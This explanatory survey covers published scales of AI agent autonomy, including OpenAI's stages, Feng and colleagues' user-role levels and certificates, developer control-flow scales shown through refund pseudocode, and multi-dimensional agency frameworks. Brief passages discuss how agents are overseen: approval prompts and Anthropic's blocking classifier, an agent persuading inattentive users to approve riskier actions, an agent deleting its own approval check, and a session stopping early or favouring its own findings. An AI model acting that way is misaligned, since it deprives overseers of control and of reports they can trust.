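Bloomberg presented the scale as tracking progress towards human-level AI, but the upper stages may describe something more powerful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains. He distinguishes three forms: a mind like a human's but much faster, a mind that is vastly smarter, and a system that performs better by combining many smaller intelligences. A Reasoner that matched a person with a doctorate would probably answer far faster, which arguably makes it an example of the first form. An Innovator that made discoveries people could not make might be vastly smarter than they are. A stage 5 system built from many cooperating agents would resemble the third form.

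The strength of this objection depends on how well the systems must perform. People already invent things and run organizations, so a system that did either at an ordinary human level need not be superintelligent. Bostrom's general definition requires much better performance across many domains, so speed alone would not be enough. The objection is stronger at stage 5, because no individual can do all the work of a large company. A system that could would get more done than any one person, but it might still not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of artificial superintelligence, which requires outperforming large groups of experts.

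The scale does not mark where AGI or superintelligence begins. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at stage 4, at stage 5 or at some unannounced stage 6. The Decoder matched stage 5 to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but the two are not equivalent. A system could run a taxi company without being able to do most other economically valuable work. A system that outperformed individual workers at most jobs, as the charter requires, might still be poor at coordinating thousands of copies of itself.

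The missing label mattered financially because, under the terms of the time, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Goldman thought that reaching AGI would therefore benefit OpenAI, and that a vague scale let the company keep its plans to itself. The maker of the commentary video saw an incentive to define AGI so that it stayed as far off as possible, and wondered whether this explained why the top stage was so demanding. Neither had evidence that the contract influenced the scale.

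The best reply to these objections is that OpenAI made the scale to communicate progress, and a rough list can do this without classifying every system correctly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward `Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) describes it as an effort to help people understand the company's thinking. Altman said in October that OpenAI used the levels because the word AGI had become "so overloaded". An investor can still learn from the scale that the company hopes to build agents and then innovators after chatbots, even if AlphaFold does not fit.

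This reply deals well with the counterexamples about order, but it is less convincing as a defence of OpenAI's claims about its own position. OpenAI said on X that the levels were meant to "categorize and track" progress. Saying that a company has moved from stage 1 to stage 2 is informative only if people know what would have kept it at stage 1. Axios made a similar complaint in July 2024, warning that "reasoning" and "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

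## Levels defined by the user's role

OpenAI's published stages do not specify how often an agent may stop to ask its user for help. Feng and colleagues based their scale on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They published it in 2025 as an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, mainly for developers who decide how an agent will work with people. Google DeepMind's autonomy table uses some of the same role names, but applies them to the AI instead of the user.

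| Level and user's role | Who plans | How the user can intervene | When the agent stops to ask | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The user | Directs all the work | Before acting on its own suggestions | Planning, and invoking or approving each action |
| 2: Collaborator | Both | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time | Often, as the two share out tasks and report problems | Passing control back and forth, and a shared view of progress |
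| 3: Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Pauses the agent and requests changes | When it needs expertise, preferences or missing information | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as simple approval |
| 4: Approver | The agent | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval of consequential actions, and a say in which actions need it |
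| 5: Observer | The agent | Shuts the agent down | Never | An emergency off switch |

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent. Its model can operate a computer about as well as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, and its tools let it navigate programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. The agent shares an ordinary computer with its user, who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the United States economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

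At level 1, the user breaks this request into smaller jobs and decides to read some reports before looking at data. When she opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarizes a report if she clicks a button, and looks up related work on a concept she highlights. When she later writes code to chart a dataset, the agent offers to complete her lines. It does none of the work until she asks or accepts a suggestion. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone must be legally accountable, and for users who want to build their own skills.

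At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She gives the agent the reports to read and summarize, and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent cannot get past a paywall, it tells her, and she lets it skip the article. If she sees it repeating the same search or citing papers that do not exist, she can take over. The drawback is that an agent busy with its own tasks may not be available when she wants it.

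The level 3 agent plans to review the literature, read a few works closely, write research questions and gather data to answer them. The user tells the agent she wants to see the questions before any data analysis, so it drops the last step from its plan. As it works, it asks her which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. She can comment on its document, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but she cannot take over. The agent has to learn what she knows and when her advice would help, so Feng and colleagues expect it may need a training period with her.

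At level 4, the user says in advance which events require her approval, such as reaching a login screen. The agent shows her its plan but does not wait for comments. It asks for the passwords it needs, skips other articles it cannot open, and chooses its own datasets. If an analysis tool requires an access key she does not have, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm that she wants an informal document in bullet points. The user avoids many small decisions, but an agent that stores her passwords is a more serious security risk.

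At level 5, the user sends the request and receives a finished report. The agent changes its plan as it reads, writes and runs the analysis code, and revises the text several times. If it gets stuck, it keeps trying solutions or finds another way. She can read its activity log, but her only way to intervene is to switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up with nobody to correct them. They find it easier to justify in a sealed environment, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. It could also make sense if the material were so complex that user intervention would worsen the result.

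### The two hardest boundaries

The collaborator and consultant roles can look very similar at the start of a job, when the agent drafts a plan, shows it to the user and works in a document she can see. Only a collaborator can change the work herself, for example by deleting an unwanted step from the plan. A consultant has to ask the agent to delete the step, wait for a new version, and explain again if the agent misunderstands.

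The boundary between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on the user interface. In the worked example, the user shares a computer with the agent, so even at level 3 she could copy its document and rewrite the copy. That would not make her a collaborator, because level 2 requires a way for her to take over the agent's work and hand it back. Feng and colleagues say only that a level 3 agent "may" lack a takeover mechanism. If an agent has one but its user does none of the task herself, the division of work is a better guide to the agent's level than the mechanism is.

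Agents ask consultants and approvers different kinds of questions. A level 3 agent might ask the user, as a consultant, what she most wants from a report, while a level 4 agent might choose the format itself and ask her, as an approver, to confirm it. The number of interruptions does not determine the level. An agent that encounters twenty login screens could interrupt an approver twenty times, while another agent might ask a consultant for advice only twice.

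The worked example blurs this boundary slightly. Feng and colleagues say that level 4 agents contact their users only to resolve obstacles, but the choice of format is not obviously an obstacle. If the user rejects the bullet points, the agent offers her other formats, which is a way of learning her preferences. The clearest test is whether the agent had already made the decision when it contacted her.

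An agent that asks for approval is not necessarily at level 4, since a level 1 agent also needs approval before it carries out its own suggestions. The coding agent showed its developer every change in the afternoon. She was an operator if she chose each bug and decided how to fix it, but closer to an approver if the agent worked out the fixes and needed only her permission. Yet Feng and colleagues say that an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Level 4 must therefore mean that most actions go ahead without approval, and an agent that plans everything but cannot act without permission does not fit any level well.

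### Where products fall

Feng and colleagues placed 14 systems on the scale, using public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

| Level | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| 2 | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
| 3 | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5 | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. IdeaSynth, Cocoa, Co-Gym, SWE-agent, Voyager and The AI Scientist come from research papers, so their ratings remain valid for the versions in those papers. A later survey shows that the ratings of commercial products have become outdated faster.

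*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents. It included only agents that reached at least level 2. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers up to 31 December 2025, and did not test how the agents behaved. Kevin Feng is also the first author of the original scale, so the Index is not independent evidence that others find the levels useful.

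Most of the agents worked across a range of levels. Chat assistants that wait for the user after each turn were at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. Enterprise platforms were at levels 1 and 2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the deployed agents often ran at levels 3 to 5. Some products in the chat category went above level 3. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at levels 1 to 4.

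These findings make several of the June 2025 entries look out of date. OpenAI has replaced Operator with ChatGPT Agent, which covers a wider range than Operator's single level. Gemini Deep Research was listed at level 3, but the Index gives "deep research" as an example of a mode that works at levels 3 to 5. The Copilot name now covers both an assistant that waits for instructions and agents that businesses can build in Microsoft Copilot Studio to start when an email arrives and finish the task without human involvement.

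The Index also found four agents that work autonomously but have no documented way for the user to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They may have stop controls that are not publicly documented, but an agent with none would not qualify even for level 5, which requires an off switch. According to the AI Agent Index website, only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

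### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues support their view of autonomy as a design decision mainly with the worked example. They add that a capable model is useful at every level. An agent has to detect when a choice depends on the user's preferences if the user is an operator, and interrupt only when the user's advice is worth it if the user is a consultant. Feng and colleagues therefore disagree with earlier frameworks that associate powerful capabilities mainly with higher autonomy, and deny that more autonomy makes an agent better.

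Anthropic made this kind of choice with Claude Code. In March 2026, the agent by default asked for approval of every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. When an action is blocked, Claude finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The same model can run in either mode, but the user has much less to do in auto mode.

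Capability still affects which design is sensible. Anthropic spent months testing the classifier before it changed the default, and it would have had good reason to keep the old default if the classifier had been worse. The worked example shows that a developer could give one agent five different relationships with its user, but Feng and colleagues did not build the five versions or compare their reports, so the level 5 report might be much worse than the level 2 report.

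*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy by the agent's capability rather than the user's role. An agent's level is the greatest task complexity at which it still meets a chosen success rate. Under this definition, a developer cannot raise an agent's autonomy just by removing its approval prompts, because the agent would have to succeed at harder tasks. This definition is useful to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone, who needs to know how difficult a task it can finish. Role-based levels are more useful to someone investigating an accident, who needs to know whether a person was supposed to approve the action.

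Other papers also treat autonomy as a design choice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five levels for regulated settings, using them to describe where a person checks the work, who is accountable and how errors are found. It adds a separate scale of agency for what the agent can do. Whether an action can be undone belongs on the agency scale, because a person's approval does not make a deleted record easier to recover. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar distinction inside a large company, where an agent's capability is considered in setting the level of autonomy it is allowed but does not determine that level.

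### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate so that other people can find out how much autonomy a developer has chosen to give an agent. The certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level at which the agent may operate. It would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. An agent with a level 4 certificate could still work at a lower level, such as collaborating with its user. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

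To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. Feng and colleagues modelled it on the safety case, which sets out what a system must achieve to count as safe, the evidence that it does, and the conditions in which the argument holds. An outside body would then run its own tests, perhaps using the assisted evaluations that Feng and colleagues also propose, and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. The outside body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.

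The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment changed. A new tool for editing a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could change how it divides work with its user. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates.

They expect the certificates to help with safety assessments. Suppose a company's safety policy treats an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 5 agent passes a test of this ability, while a level 4 agent fails because it stops for approval. If one click from a user would let the level 4 agent succeed, the two pose similar risks despite their different test results. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions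 that never came, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for people to steer or audit it easily.

The difficult part of an autonomy case is showing that the agent will operate "no higher" than the claimed level. An agent might ask before each of a hundred test payments and still make the next one without asking. A developer could make a stronger case by using ordinary code to block every payment until the user approves it. But that works only for actions the developer can list in advance, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to identify consequential actions.

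A certificate would not guarantee human supervision either. An agent's user may be another AI agent, so a level 3 agent could consult its user regularly without a person seeing any of the questions. A buyer who wanted human oversight would need the certificate to specify who the user was.

The TrustX risk framework of July 2026 adopts the five levels but includes no outside check on the rating. The person assessing an agent chooses the level that fits best. Liu and colleagues advise reassessment if the agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change, which resembles the renewal rule for certificates. A company that rates its own agent has a reason to choose level 4 over level 5, because level 5 automatically puts the agent in the highest risk tier.

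### Approvals given without attention

Level 4 depends on users reading what they approve, and Feng and colleagues list inattentive approval as an open problem. They also worry that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside vendor run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

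The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they would have to repair themselves. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive, which would be a problem for any agent that relies on such prompts.

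Moving from manual approval to auto mode reduces the user's involvement and so raises the agent's autonomy level, but it may also stop more of the dangerous commands. The classifier's checks do not lower the agent's level, because the classifier did not make the original request and so is not the agent's user. A regulator who treated a higher level as proof of weaker oversight could therefore be wrong.

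The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan includes choices the user can disagree with, such as the order of the steps or the method, whereas a prompt to run a routine command usually does not. A developer who wants real supervision might do better to consult the user about the plan than to ask for dozens of approvals later. Anthropic's figures are not a direct test of this, because they do not show whether the rejections improved the work.

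Experienced users seem to supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. They resemble approvers or observers if one counts the agent's requests, but they actively stop it when something looks wrong. The scale covers users' ability to intervene but not how often they do so.

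### A level that changes within one task

An agent can also move between levels during a single job. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an old payment library. She acts as a consultant at first, commenting on its plan and having it rewrite two steps. Then she becomes an approver, letting it edit the code alone and approving only the change to the live database. When the last test keeps failing, she takes over the file and fixes it herself, as a collaborator would.

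If an agent works at several levels, a certificate could record the highest one it is allowed to reach. That would be useful for limiting risk, but it would give little information about how the agent works the rest of the time. The Index gives a range, which is more informative, although "levels 1 to 4" does not show when Claude Code is at level 1 or what moves it to level 4. A fuller record would give a level for each stage of the work and identify who can change it. For Claude Code, the user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, while an administrator can set the default for a whole organization or turn auto mode off.

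Users may not notice when the level changes. Staufer and colleagues warn that one chat window can take a person from a simple question at level 1 to autonomous actions on the web at level 4, so the user may not expect a request to have consequences outside the conversation. ChatGPT Agent reduces this risk by asking for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. In HubSpot Breeze, a platform for building business agents, the level can change after setup. Customers work at levels 1 to 3 while they set up an agent, and Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can then run in the background at level 5 without approval or any involvement from the person who configured them.

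## Developer scales from fixed workflows to self-directed agents

Programmers who build agents often use scales that grade how much of a program's control flow a language model determines. Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including which branch it takes and how often it repeats a loop. In ordinary software, the developer specifies all of this in code, but in an agent, a language model may determine some of it while the program runs.

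In *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) lists three decisions that a developer can leave to the model: what each step produces, which step comes next, and which steps are available. Ou wrote the guide for LangChain, which makes tools for building applications with language models. None of these decisions involves the user, whose role Feng and colleagues use to define their levels.

### One refund request in five programs

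Suppose a customer's new kettle arrives cracked. She requests a refund through the online shop's form, giving her order number and a description of the damage. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. Its developer could handle the request with any of five programs, shown here in simplified code where `model(...)` calls the language model.

In a fixed chain, the developer writes every step in order.

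```
order = find_order(form.order_number)
approved = order.days_since_delivery <= 30
if approved: refund(order)
summary = model("Summarize the complaint", form.complaint)
send(model("Write a reply", summary, approved))
```

The model writes a summary and a reply, but its output can't change which line of code runs next. It can still cause trouble, for example by promising the customer a replacement that the shop doesn't have.

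A router has the model sort the request, then runs one of several fixed chains.

```
kind = model("Refund, technical fault or question?", form.complaint)
if kind == "refund": run_refund_chain(form)
elif kind == "fault": run_repair_chain(form)
else: run_question_chain(form)
```

If the model mistakes the cracked kettle for a technical fault, the customer gets repair instructions. The developer still wrote everything that happens inside each branch.

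For a single tool call, the developer gives the model a list of functions it can call, known as tools. The model picks one and fills in its inputs.

```
tools = [refund, replace, send_voucher]
tool, arguments = model("Choose one tool", form, tools)
result = run(tool, arguments)
send(model("Write a reply", result))
```

The model now also sets the amount, so it might refund $15 for a dented lid. It also has to apply the 30-day rule unless the developer builds that into `refund`. Whatever the model picks, the program makes one call, sends a reply and stops.

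A loop lets the model see each result before it chooses the next tool.

```
history = [form]
for step in range(20):
    tool, arguments = model("Choose the next tool, or finish", history, tools)
    if tool == finish: break
    history.append(run(tool, arguments))
```

With a longer list of tools, the model might look up the order, ask the customer for a photograph, find that the kettle is out of stock and then issue a refund. The model normally decides when to end the run, but the developer has set a limit of 20 steps.

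The last program has the model write its own code.

```
history = [form]
for step in range(20):
    code = model("Write the next piece of code, or finish", history)
    if code == finish: break
    history.append(execute(code))
```

Perhaps the customer paid half with a gift card and half in another currency, and the shop has no tool for splitting a refund. An agent that can only choose from a list would have to give up or send a voucher. An agent that writes its own code can create a function to split the refund, and can do anything else the computer and the payment service allow its code to do.

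| Program | Who decides the next step | Who chooses the tools | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | The developer | The developer | The last line of code |
| Router | The model picks a branch, and the developer wrote its steps | The developer | The last line of that branch |
| Single tool call | The developer | The model, from the developer's list | The reply after one call |
| Loop | The model | The model, from the developer's list | The model or the step limit |
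| Code-writing agent | The model | The model, which can also write new ones | The model or the step limit |

### The published scales

Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building library smolagents, has a six-row table of "agency levels" with a line of example code for each. "Agency" here means the model's influence on program flow, which is narrower than Feng and colleagues' use of the word. Each row is rated from zero to three stars. A single tool call and a multi-step agent both get two stars, even though only the multi-step agent decides what to do next and when to stop. Programs that can start other agents and agents that write code both get three.

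*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapted the table to give each of five levels its own rating. The four researchers, all at Hugging Face, removed the row for programs that start other agents, because systems at different levels can be combined in that way. They also added a column for who is in control. With a router, people control how each function works and the system controls when it runs. With a multi-step agent, people control only which functions exist. At the top level, a "fully autonomous agent" creates and runs new code, and the column lists only the system as in control.

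Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at this top level, because complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control. Their text defines such agents more narrowly than their table does, as systems whose code can go "beyond predefined constraints". The code-writing refund agent meets the table's description, but it arguably would not meet the text's definition if it ran in a sealed environment and could reach only a payment service that capped refunds at $100. Hugging Face's own documentation recommends code as a more flexible way for agents to express their actions than lists of tool names and arguments. The paper opposes that design if the table's wording is used.

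Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) divides systems into workflows, where the developer's code sets the path, and agents, where the model does. An agent often runs until the task is complete, though developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations. The agent may also pause to ask a person for feedback. Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents*, part of the Java toolkit's documentation, repeats the distinction, as does Ou's guide.

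Some of Anthropic's workflows give the model a lot of control. In the "orchestrator-workers" pattern, a central model breaks a job into subtasks that the developer did not define and assigns them to other model calls. Anthropic presumably counts this as a workflow because the developer fixed the arrangement of one coordinator and several workers. Whether a system counts as a workflow or an agent can therefore depend on how much of the arrangement a reader treats as part of the predefined path.

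The first version of LangChain's scale, in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture* (Chase, 2023), had five levels: a single model call, a chain of calls, a router, a state machine and an agent. The state machine runs the model in a loop, where it can pick the next step only from transitions the developer has listed in code. *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (Chase, 2024) has six levels, from plain code with no model to an "autonomous agent". This agent decides which steps are available, for example by changing its own prompts, tools or code.

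The new description moved some systems down a level. Chase's 2023 example of an agent was OpenAI's GPTs, customized chatbots that call tools in a loop until they have an answer. A GPT limited to the tools its maker provided does not decide which steps are available, so under the 2024 wording it is closer to a state machine. LangChain's *What is an agent?* instead gives as an example of the top level Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft and builds, remembers and reuses its own tools.

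Google's scale grades what a system can draw on more than who controls its flow. Blount, Gulli and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to Agents*, describe five levels:

- **Level 0** is a model with no tools. It can explain the rules of baseball but cannot look up last night's Yankees score.
- **Level 1** adds tools, such as a search engine that can find the score.
- **Level 2** plans jobs with several parts and uses each result to frame the next step. Asked for a good coffee shop halfway between two offices, it finds the midpoint and then searches there for places with at least four stars.
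- **Level 3** is a team. To launch a pair of headphones, a "project manager" agent assigns the market research, press release and web page to specialist agents.
- **Level 4** adds what the team lacks. If nobody on it can track social media reactions to the headphones, the manager has a new agent built to do so.

From level 1 upwards, the model plans, acts and observes the result until it has completed its plan, so these levels do not differ in who decides the next step or when to stop. Blount and colleagues distinguish agents from models in static workflows, so the fixed chain and the router have no clear place on the scale. Their paper accompanied a free online course that had reached more than 1.5 million learners, according to Nawalgaria and Guan (2026) in *Join the new AI Agents Vibe Coding Course from Google and Kaggle*. The levels are therefore widely taught, but the learner count does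 not show how many developers use them.

| Refund program | Hugging Face | Mitchell and colleagues | Anthropic | Chase, 2024 version | Blount and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | No stars: simple processor | Simple processor | Workflow | Chain | No clear level |
| Router | One star: router | Router | Workflow | Router | No clear level |
| Single tool call | Two stars: tool call | Tool call | Neither: a model with tools is a building block for both | Router | Level 1 |
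| Loop | Two stars: multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Agent | State machine | Level 1 or 2, depending on the planning |
| Code-writing agent | Three stars: code agent | Fully autonomous agent | Agent | Autonomous agent, if it adds to its own tools | Level 4, if it builds tools to fill gaps |

Published definitions don't settle whether a router is an agent. LangChain defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow. This includes routers, though LangChain acknowledges that most people don't have them in mind when they say "agent". Ou writes that an agent starts when the model chooses the next step, then adopts Anthropic's definition of a workflow. Under these two standards, the refund router is both an agent and a workflow, and calling it a router avoids having to choose between the terms.

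### Reading the level from the design

These scales are practical because anyone with the source code can usually find a system's level without running it. The reader looks for places where the model's output selects a branch, a tool or another pass through a loop. Proposals to score autonomy by inspecting code use the same approach. A good diagram can be enough. Chase used published diagrams to show that two products people thought of as autonomous agents were lower on his scale. GPT-Researcher always wrote sub-questions, found links for each, summarized them and combined the summaries into a report, so it was closer to a complex chain. Sweep.dev, a coding product, made a new plan if its work failed a check, but its developers had defined every transition, so it was a state machine.

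A system's autonomy level also helps a developer anticipate the work it will require. As the model controls more of the workflow, LangChain advises checking the intermediate steps as well as the answer, and testing the system several times because randomness builds up from step to step. The developer will also want a way to correct a run in progress.

For this reason, Hugging Face recommends avoiding agentic behaviour where a fixed workflow will do. Its example is a website for surfing trips. If every customer wants either to search for information or to contact the sales team, the developer can code both paths in advance. But one customer might have forgotten his passport, expect to arrive up to two days late, and want to know whether he can surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance. A loop with tools for checking the weather, travel distances and staff availability could handle that request.

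Code shows what the model is allowed to decide, which may be more than it decides in practice. In 99 cases out of 100, the refund loop might look up the order, issue a refund and finish. It would still be a multi-step agent, although a chain could handle those 99 cases.

### Control of the flow without autonomy

If an employee at the shop must approve every action in the refund loop before it runs, the program is still a multi-step agent on the Hugging Face table, because the model chooses each tool and decides when to finish. But the agent can't act without a person's approval. Ou recommends such pauses for sensitive or irreversible actions, and a refund could be either. A shop that followed this advice would have an agent near the top of a developer scale but with little autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense.

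The fixed chain, by contrast, gets no stars, but it could issue refunds for months without any employee looking at them. If a courier began recording the wrong delivery dates, the chain would wrongly pay or refuse thousands of customers until somebody noticed.

Mitchell and colleagues describe their levels as a decrease in both the user's input and the code written by the developer, and argue that risks to people grow as the user gives up control. The refund programs complicate this argument, because the customer can fill in the same form at every level, and only how much the developer decides in advance changes. The person in control of the fixed chain may be a programmer who no longer works at the shop.

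Their argument is stronger as a claim about developers. The fixed chain can only repeat mistakes that someone wrote into it or failed to guard against. The code-writing agent can take actions that no one at the shop anticipated, and if it can edit the shop's software, it could delete the line of code that requests an employee's approval.

### Agents that start agents and write workflows

A program that starts other agents can be at more than one level at once. If the refund router started a code-writing agent for difficult cases, the outer program would still be a router, but the agent inside it would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Google's level 4 has a similar problem. In Blount and colleagues' example, the manager creates the social media agent by calling AgentCreator, a tool the developer supplied. For the manager, this is an ordinary tool call in a loop. The system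 also writes new code only if AgentCreator writes a program rather than just filling in a template.

Claude Code fits the division between workflows and agents even less neatly. In late May 2026 it gained "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that starts and coordinates other agents. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one session can run tens to hundreds of these agents in parallel. The script contains the loops and branches, so Claude no longer decides after each result what to start next. The software stops the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers so that a relaunched run makes the same calls to its agents, according to Anthropic's documentation.

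While the script runs, the system fits Anthropic's definition of a workflow because code sets the path. But a model wrote that code for the task, which matches the top row of Mitchell and colleagues' table. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases before a run and lets them read the script or cancel. In a mode called ultracode, Claude decides which tasks need a workflow.

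Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains why a developer might want the plan in code. On a long job, a single Claude session may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It also tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them, and it can lose track of instructions as it summarizes earlier work. Separate agents with narrow goals are meant to reduce these problems. The model therefore gives up some moment-to-moment control of the workflow so that the system can do a larger job with less supervision, the opposite of what one would expect from the developer scales.

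Jarred Sumner used such workflows to convert Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, as he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that four groups of 16 agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, with two reviews of every change. Nothing compiled at first, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors. Sumner chose the four groups himself when the work was going too slowly, so the scripts alone would not show how much of the process a person directed.

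A user can also save a script and run it again. The shop could ask Claude to write a workflow that sorts its refund requests, save it, and have Claude Code repeat it at regular intervals. For this kind of job, Anthropic suggests that agents that read messages from the public should not be able to take powerful actions, such as issuing a refund, in case a message contains malicious instructions. The system creates and runs new code on the day Claude writes the script, but a month later the same script is a predefined path, and it may never have been read by anyone at the shop.

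## Scales that grade several dimensions of agency

The shop's fixed refund chain can run for months without supervision, but it does only one job. A code-writing agent can do far more but needs an employee's approval for every action. Ranking the two on a single scale means deciding whether independence or capability matters more. Some researchers put off that decision by grading several properties separately, so each system gets a level for each property instead of one overall number.

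### Agenticness

OpenAI researchers took a step in this direction in December 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define "agenticness" as how far a system can reach difficult goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. They saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4, so they divided agenticness into four components:

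- **Goal complexity** is how hard the system's goals would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that can only sort the questions by subject.
- **Environmental complexity** is how complicated the settings are in which the system succeeds. An expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone.
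- **Adaptability** is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer service staff have more of it than a rule-based program.
- **Independent execution** is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human intervention. A car at SAE level 3 has more of it than one that a person must drive throughout.

Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake that instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, which would have reduced the assistant's independent execution but left the complexity of its goals much the same. A single agenticness score would not distinguish between these two dimensions.

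The four components have no numbered levels. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from self-motivation, because they generally expect people to set an agent's goals.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, grades systems on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence is roughly how consistent a system's memory and intentions stay over time. To be graded, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first requirement, so it gets no grades. Systems that meet all three requirements get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each dimension.

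### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

In April 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind proposed numbered levels for four dimensions of agency: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draws these dimensions from a comparison of seven definitions of an agent. It is mainly for people who make rules about agents, since each dimension raises different questions about oversight.

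Three of the dimensions have a simple list of levels. The "principal" in the table is whoever directs the agent, usually a person.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: acts only as the principal dictates | No goal, so not an agent | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Restricted: automates one task, with the principal directly overseeing the others | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
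| 2 | Partial: automates a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Intermediate: does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | A complex goal split into fairly direct subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
| 4 | High: does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
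| 5 | Full: does all tasks without oversight | Goals the agent generates itself, or works out from vague instructions | Every human cognitive task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not think developers should aim for level 5 autonomy, because the principal loses control at that level. They would make an exception only for a system that has significantly limited capabilities, is reliably aligned with its principal's aims, and has wholly contained effects.

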